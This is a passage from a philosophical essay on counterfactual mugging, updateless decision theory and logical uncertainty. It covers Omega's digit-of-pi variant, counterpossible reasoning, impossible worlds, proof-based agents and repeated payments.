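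The article itself suggests that we stop calling such choices rational. A person can decide now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed herself to, including in situations she hasn't foreseen. If she later meets Omega, she pays out of loyalty to her past self, not because paying is in her interest. The article compares this to telling yourself at night to get up early and then doing it, although you no longer want to.

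This explains how a sensible person might come to pay, without claiming that losing $100 for nothing is the best choice. It works best for someone who made the commitment before Omega tossed the coin. If she never made it, it is hard to see to whom she would be disloyal by refusing. She also differs from Machina's mother, who refuses a second toss because of a fact about actual people, namely that she has already treated her children fairly. The approach also fails to avoid metaphysics, as its author concedes, because a full defence of paying has to say something about other realities or about the past.

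### What would settle the dispute

People's responses to Omega's offers could show that someone gives the heads world little weight, but not whether a person who always follows the updateless policy does so out of concern for other worlds, and they could not settle who is right.

Part of the dispute is about which values a person may have. A commenter on *SUDT* argued that the choice between H and T depends entirely on whether the agent cares about worlds she is not in, and that someone who cares only about her own world can reasonably choose H. Fallenstein partly agreed, saying that a decision theory should not tell people what to value. On this view, someone who cares only about the actual world makes no mistake by refusing Omega, even if she chooses by the updateless formula.

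But it is unclear whether an agent can keep such a limited concern. Before the toss she does not know which world is hers, so she has reason to want money in both. After the toss she wants it only in her own. Dai compares this to copying a selfish person. Each copy will care more about itself than about the other, although the original had no reason to favour either. In a comment on *in defense of anthropically updating edt*, he asks whether people should freeze their selfish values, rewind them to an earlier state, or keep a decision theory that others would call irrational. He has no answer to this question. A good argument that values should not shift in this way would be a strong reason to pay, while a good defence of letting them shift would justify refusing.

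Those who favour paying must also say how far back in time an agent should go when judging her policy. If she judges it from just before she learned anything about the coin, she pays Omega in Nesov's case. In the purple variant, she should choose H if she judges from any point in her lifetime, and T only if she judges from before she could have seen Alpha Centauri. If she went back to a point where she knew nothing at all, she would have no evidence about which predictors exist, so she could not rule out No-mega. Choosing a point is even harder if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, because the digit could never have been different.

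## Preferences over outcomes that logic rules out

When Omega tosses a coin, there is a possible world in which it lands the other way. Nesov's sequel, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), replaces the coin with a digit of pi, so there is no such world. Anyone who pays in this version gives up money for a gain that was logically impossible, though she may not have known that beforehand.

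### Omega and a digit of pi

Omega tells you that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and asks you for $100 because 8 is even. An odd digit corresponds to heads. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given the same $10,000 to someone it predicted would pay when the digit was even.

Mathematics settles every digit of pi, but people can still be unsure of digits they haven't calculated. This is called *logical uncertainty*. Yuan (2016) introduces it in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* by asking for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit. Someone who cannot calculate a digit might reasonably treat even and odd as equally likely. This violates ordinary probability theory, which requires anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic to be certain of everything that follows from them.

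An updateless agent compares policies by adding up their results over possible worlds. No possible world has an odd 10,000th digit, so she has to decide whether to include the odd case. Suppose one agent cannot calculate the digit and starts with a probability of 1/2 for each case, while another can calculate it at once and starts with a probability of 1 for even.

| | Paying | Refusing |
|---|---|---|
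| Cannot calculate the digit | 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 | 0 |
| Can calculate the digit | 0 × 10,000 − 1 × 100 = −100 | 0 |

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, a 2013 LessWrong article, calls the agent who cannot calculate, and so pays, "stupid", and the agent who can, and so refuses, "smart". It points out that the two can come into conflict. Suppose the stupid agent has to write the program for a smart agent that will face Omega on her behalf. She will write one that pays, because by her reckoning paying is worth $4,950. A smart agent that refuses would therefore be acting against its creator's wishes.

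*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) treats the creator's decision to write a program that pays as a single bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Anyone willing to bet on unknown digits should take it. If they also believe that a rational agent does whatever it would have committed itself to beforehand, they should still pay when the answer looks as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. People who refuse to pay Omega in the coin version already reject that belief, so the argument gives a reason to pay here only to people who would pay in the coin version.

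In Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), you are a machine that wants only paperclips. Omega has calculated that the millionth digit of pi is odd, so it has put you in charge of a universe that can produce 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. Had the digit been even, a machine that wants only staples would have controlled a universe that could produce 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The staple machine asks you to hand over control, on the grounds that you would both have agreed to swap control before you knew the digit. At that point, you would have expected 0.5 × 10²⁰ paperclips from swapping and 0.5 × 10¹⁰ from keeping control.

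Dai asks how far this reasoning goes. If you should honour a deal you would have made without knowing the millionth digit, perhaps you should also honour one you would have made without knowing that 1 + 1 = 2. In his more practical example, two people building an AI together disagree about its goals. They can fix a compromise now, or let the AI work one out later, when it knows how efficiently it can serve each of them. The staple machine's reasoning suggests that they should bargain as if they knew even less than they do.

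One participant in the discussion first thought the paperclip machine should keep control, because both machines know the digit and can use it when they coordinate, and the staple machine has nothing to offer in return. But Dai pointed out that if the paperclip machine had had the chance before calculating the digit, it would have chosen to become one that hands over control. The participant ended up unsure what the right decision was, and Dai said he was too.

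### What Omega would have to predict

In the coin version, Omega can predict what you would do on tails by imagining that you see tails. Prediction is harder with a digit of pi, because you might calculate the digit. If the digit is really odd, Omega has to predict what you would do if it were even, and it matters whether Omega also imagines your calculation giving the wrong answer.

A LessWrong commenter noticed that a person with a reliable calculator might then do better than someone who always pays. She can refuse when her calculation agrees with Omega and pay when it doesn't. If the digit is even, she confirms this and keeps her $100. If it is odd, Omega imagines telling her that it is even, and in that imagined scenario she catches the error and pays.

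| Policy | Digit is even | Digit is odd; Omega imagines her calculation coming out right | Digit is odd; Omega imagines it coming out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | −$100 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Pay only if the calculation contradicts Omega | $0 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If Omega does not change her calculation, checking is the best policy and she loses nothing by it. A real conflict arises only if Omega supposes that the mathematics itself, and everything she uses to check it, came out differently.

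Nesov proposed that Omega does this by altering the agent's program. If the program contains a step that checks whether the digit is odd, Omega replaces that step's result with the opposite one and runs the rest unchanged. The altered program contains no contradiction because it is a different program.

A commenter asked what Omega would do if the digit were replaced by the number 0, so that it had to work out how you would act if 0 were odd. Nesov answered that the method still applies but would be harder to carry out, because much more of a person's thinking depends on knowing whether 0 is even. The commenter thought that there was no objective answer even for a digit of pi, and that the result would depend on the details of Omega's program. If you knew those details and the prize was large enough, you would rewrite yourself so that Omega got the answer you wanted.

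This is a strong objection. Someone in the same discussion asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. A person multiplying in decimal would add 30 and 8 to get 38, but a machine multiplying in binary might never compute 3 × 3 separately. The answer depends on the method of calculation as well as the false supposition.

Under Nesov's proposal, a person who finds that the digit is even may again suspect that she is Omega's simulation, because an altered copy of her would find the same thing. She may then pay for that reason, even if she doesn't care about anything impossible.

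### Paying a penny for either digit

Another LessWrong commenter defended caring about both cases by proposing that you care about a hypothetical situation if you would pay a penny today, unconditionally, to stop your loved ones from dying in it. The commenter argued that you would pay to protect them in the case where a distant digit of pi is even and again in the case where it is odd, while knowing that one of these cases provably does not exist. The commenter concluded that a decision theory should start from what a person cares about rather than from what exists, particularly if that person has little time to decide.

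The test does show that a preference can be about something that logic rules out, and B's hope for the creatures may be an example. A theory that excluded every impossible case would be useless to anyone who cannot tell which cases are impossible.

But the test doesn't separate caring from existence as fully as the commenter suggests. You pay both pennies because either case might be the real one. Few people would spend another penny on the odd case after calculating the digit and finding that it is even. Their willingness to pay seems to depend on whether they can rule the case out, so the test supports caring about what might exist for all one knows. Someone who pays Omega after doing the calculation must also care about a case they have already ruled out.

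### Why the standard account leaves nothing to compare

Such a person has to make sense of what would have happened if the digit had been odd. Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible "if" part a *counterpossible*. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the usual account of counterfactuals in the late 1960s and early 1970s. On this account, "the boat would have sunk if it had hit a rock" is true if the boat sinks in all the possible worlds where it hits a rock but which otherwise differ as little as possible from ours.

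If the "if" part is impossible, there are no such worlds. The boat then sinks in all of them in the trivial sense in which all the unicorns in an empty field are white. So every counterpossible is true, including both of these:

- If the digit had been odd, someone who pays would have received $10,000.
- If the digit had been odd, someone who pays would have received nothing.

An agent who tries to work out what paying is worth in the odd case gets 10,000 from one statement and 0 from the other. She gets the same two answers for refusing, so she has no basis for preferring either policy.

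The problem extends beyond pi, because logic also rules out every decision that a deterministic program does not make. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, argue that a decision theory for such agents therefore needs an account of counterpossibles. Schwarz objects that functional decision theory requires the agent to suppose that a mathematical function has a different output, but does not explain how to work out what would follow. He also doubts that the supposition has to be a mathematical falsehood, since we could suppose, for example, that the agent had been running a different program, which is possible. That might be enough for ordinary choices, but it would not help with Omega's digit, because no change to the agent makes the digit odd.

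Timothy Williamson, the defender of necessitism, also defends the standard account. He thinks some counterpossibles seem false because we rely on the rule of thumb that if one thing would have happened, its opposite would not have. The rule works only when the supposition is possible. Mathematicians often draw opposite conclusions from the same impossible supposition. For example, they show that there is no largest prime by supposing that there is one, then proving both that some larger number is prime and that it is not. This is a good defence of the account as a description of what counterfactuals mean, but someone who needs to compare two policies would still have to use something other than counterfactuals.

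### Worlds where the digit is odd

The philosopher Daniel Nolan and others add impossible worlds to the possible ones, as Priest does for non-existent objects. On this view, "If the digit had been odd, someone who pays would have received $10,000" is true if she receives the money at the closest impossible worlds where the digit is odd. At those worlds, the rest of arithmetic can stay much as it is, and Omega can keep its promises. The statement that she would have received nothing is false, as it should be.

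In ordinary logic, a contradiction implies every statement (the *principle of explosion*). Impossible worlds avoid this because the statements true at one need not include everything that follows from them. But then there are also impossible worlds where the digit is odd and Omega gives $10,000 only to people who refuse. The theory leads to the right choice only if those worlds are further from ours, and logic cannot make them further away.

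Sometimes we seem able to judge which impossible worlds are close. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of whether P equals NP, a famous open question in computer science. Most experts think it does not. If it did, the codes that protect internet traffic might fail, and it seems we could still say so after someone had proved that P and NP are different. It is harder to say what else would change if a single even digit of pi were odd. Perhaps only one calculation would come out differently, or perhaps circles would be different too.

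### Graphs and proofs

Soares and Fallenstein examine two definite procedures for evaluating counterpossibles. Their example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The players are identical programs, so they always make the same choice.

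A causal decision theorist takes the other player's choice as fixed. If *p* is the chance that the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1, so she defects. But a program logically cannot defect while its copy cooperates. Soares and Fallenstein think she should compare the 2 she gets if both cooperate with the 1 she gets if both defect, and cooperate.

One proposal uses a diagram in which arrows run from the shared program to both players' choices. To evaluate cooperating, the agent sets the program's output to "cooperate" and follows the arrows, so both choices change together. Drawing the diagram is difficult because the agent has to recognise her own program even if someone has written it in another language or disguised it. She also has to know how changing one mathematical fact affects others, such as the output of a different program whose author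 had a rough idea of how she would behave. An account of counterpossibles was supposed to explain these effects, but the agent must already know them to draw the diagram.

The other proposal relies on proofs, as Nesov's agent did with the two boxes. The agent considers the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, she goes through her actions and looks for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that taking the action leads to that outcome. She takes the first action for which she finds one. In the prisoner's dilemma, there is no proof that either action leads to 3, but there is one that cooperating leads to 2, so she cooperates. She doesn't need to locate herself in the world separately, because finding the proofs already accomplishes this.

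This method can go wrong when someone uses it to assess another program. Suppose a program can choose High, Medium or Low, which lead to outcomes of 3, 2 and 1, but always chooses Low. One can prove that it does not choose Medium. By the principle of explosion, one can then also prove that if it chooses Medium, the outcome is 3, so the method may name Medium as the best action even though High is better.

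An agent who uses the method on herself avoids this trap. If she could prove that she would not take some action, she could also prove, by explosion, that the action leads to the best outcome. She would then take it, or another action that provably leads to the best outcome. Taking it would contradict the first proof, which cannot happen if arithmetic is consistent. So either she gets the best outcome or there was no such proof. But the method requires her to know whether a proof exists, which no computer can always determine, and it fails when the outcome depends on chance. It also doesn't help with the claim that the digit is odd, which can be disproved by calculation.

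Participants in the 2012 discussion suggested accepting whichever conclusion has the shorter proof. Suppose the digit is odd, and Omega wants to know whether you would pay if it were even. There might be a short proof that you would, based on how you make decisions. A proof that you would not may have to calculate the digit first and then derive the conclusion from the contradiction, which makes it much longer. A critic asked what happens if the digit itself has a very short proof. The reply was that such a digit would be a poor substitute for a coin, since the agent would have known the answer all along. This gives Dai a partial answer about 1 + 1 = 2, but the shorter-proof rule makes the advice depend on the choice of axioms, because a fact that takes a thousand lines to prove takes one line if it is added as an axiom.

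The workshop article turns the idea into probabilities by drawing valid proofs at random, with shorter proofs more likely to be drawn. If each extra line halves the chance, a natural ten-line proof is about a billion times as likely as a forty-line proof that relies on a contradiction. The probability that paying leads to $10,000 is then the fraction of randomly drawn proofs about paying that reach that result.

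The agent also spreads her weight over several sets of axioms. One might add "the billionth digit of pi is even" to ordinary arithmetic, and another might add "the billionth digit of pi is odd". One of these sets is inconsistent, but the contradiction takes so long to reach that it hardly affects the draw. With equal weights, paying Omega is again worth 4,950.

The article has such an agent choose a program to run instead of an act, so that she can still make use of mathematics. If she were choosing between acts and was offered a plain bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, she would accept without calculating the digit. She would expect to gain $4,950, but calculating first and betting only if the digit is odd would be worth $5,000. When she chooses between programs, she can pick "calculate the digit, then decide" for the plain bet and "pay" for Omega.

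This is the most complete of these proposals, but the agent's designer has to choose its weights on different axioms. Spreading weight over axioms is also not enough. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes a similar design that fails because being updateless about which theory is true does not make an agent updateless about computations. All consistent versions of ordinary arithmetic agree about every digit of pi, so an agent can be unsure which version is right and still have no doubt about any given digit.

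### Paying every week for ever

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) gives the strongest objection to paying in updateless decision theory (UDT). Omega returns every week and asks the agent for another $100, based on the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 every week that it predicted she would pay. By the original probabilities, every payment is as good a deal as the first, so an updateless agent keeps paying forever. After a hundred weeks she has paid $10,000 and, as the article puts it, may feel foolish about a world "that never was". If Omega uses the same digit of pi each week instead of a coin toss, she makes all those payments for the sake of a logically impossible world.

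A defender of the updateless agent can answer that the agent departs from what looks best now only because her prior, the probabilities she started with, gave her a good reason. The article's reply is that a reason in the prior need not be a good one. To learn about an unfamiliar world, an agent must start by giving some weight to many strange possibilities. One might be a world of lizards who, like No-mega, richly reward people who would refuse Omega. If this world has enough weight, the updateless agent refuses Omega on Earth, however much evidence she has that there are no such lizards.

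The article suggests *eventual learning*, which lets an agent ignore a fact for a while but requires her to take every fact into account eventually. She might pay Omega for some weeks and then stop. The principle sets no deadline, and an agent who expects to update later has a reason to prevent herself from doing so. The author presents it mainly to show what is wrong with never learning, and does not insist that rationality requires it.

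He also considers treating the two cases as parties to a bargain. Suppose Omega will come five times and you have $500. One standard rule for fair bargains is to maximise the product of what the two sides end up with.

| Payments | Money if the coin landed heads | Money if it landed tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
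| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The best policy is to pay twice and then refuse. This matches the intuition that paying once may be sensible but paying endlessly is not. The author admits that the idea is rough, and an obvious gap is that the side that pays gets nothing from the deal, so it has no reason to bargain unless it is part of a larger agreement.

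A comment on the article proposes that an agent should keep her original probabilities about physics but update her beliefs about logic. She would pay if the outcome depended on a coin toss, but refuse if it depended on a digit of pi that she had already calculated. This fits the common feeling that the coin could have landed heads but the digit could not have been odd. The stupid agent and the smart one would still conflict, because someone who cannot yet calculate the digit would expect to gain from a successor that pays.

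The division is also less sharp than it looks, because it depends on how Omega chose the digit. Nesov pointed out that we can treat the digit's position as random. If Omega picked the 10,000th digit by chance, it could have picked the 10,001st, which is 5. In that possible world, Omega finds an odd digit and gives money to people who would have paid. Someone who cares only about possible worlds could pay for the sake of that one, even after checking that the 10,000th digit is 8. Paying requires caring about something impossible only if Omega had to use the 10,000th digit.

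### What a satisfactory theory would need

Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic fail when a program produces something other than its real output, and how this affects other programs. They are not sure these questions have meaningful answers. A theory that could guide choice would have to answer them well enough to make some counterpossibles true and others false. Its answers also could not depend on how somebody happened to write Omega's program.

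It would also have to specify which facts an agent should ignore when she chooses a policy. If she ignores too few, she becomes the smart agent whom her creator would not have built, and if she ignores too many, she honours bargains that depend on 1 + 1 not being 2. According to a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, the original version of that view let agents revise their starting probabilities when they became aware of new possibilities or thought harder about how to set them. Someone who calculates a digit of pi does neither, because she already knew about both possibilities and only learns which one is impossible.

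Even a complete theory of this kind might not help B after a proof that the creatures die out. Impossible worlds where the creatures survive would give B's remaining wish an object, but B wanted their survival to follow from the simple laws of their world. In those impossible worlds, either the same laws lead to survival despite the proof that they lead to extinction, or some step of the simulation breaks the laws. B might not count either as what B had hoped for.
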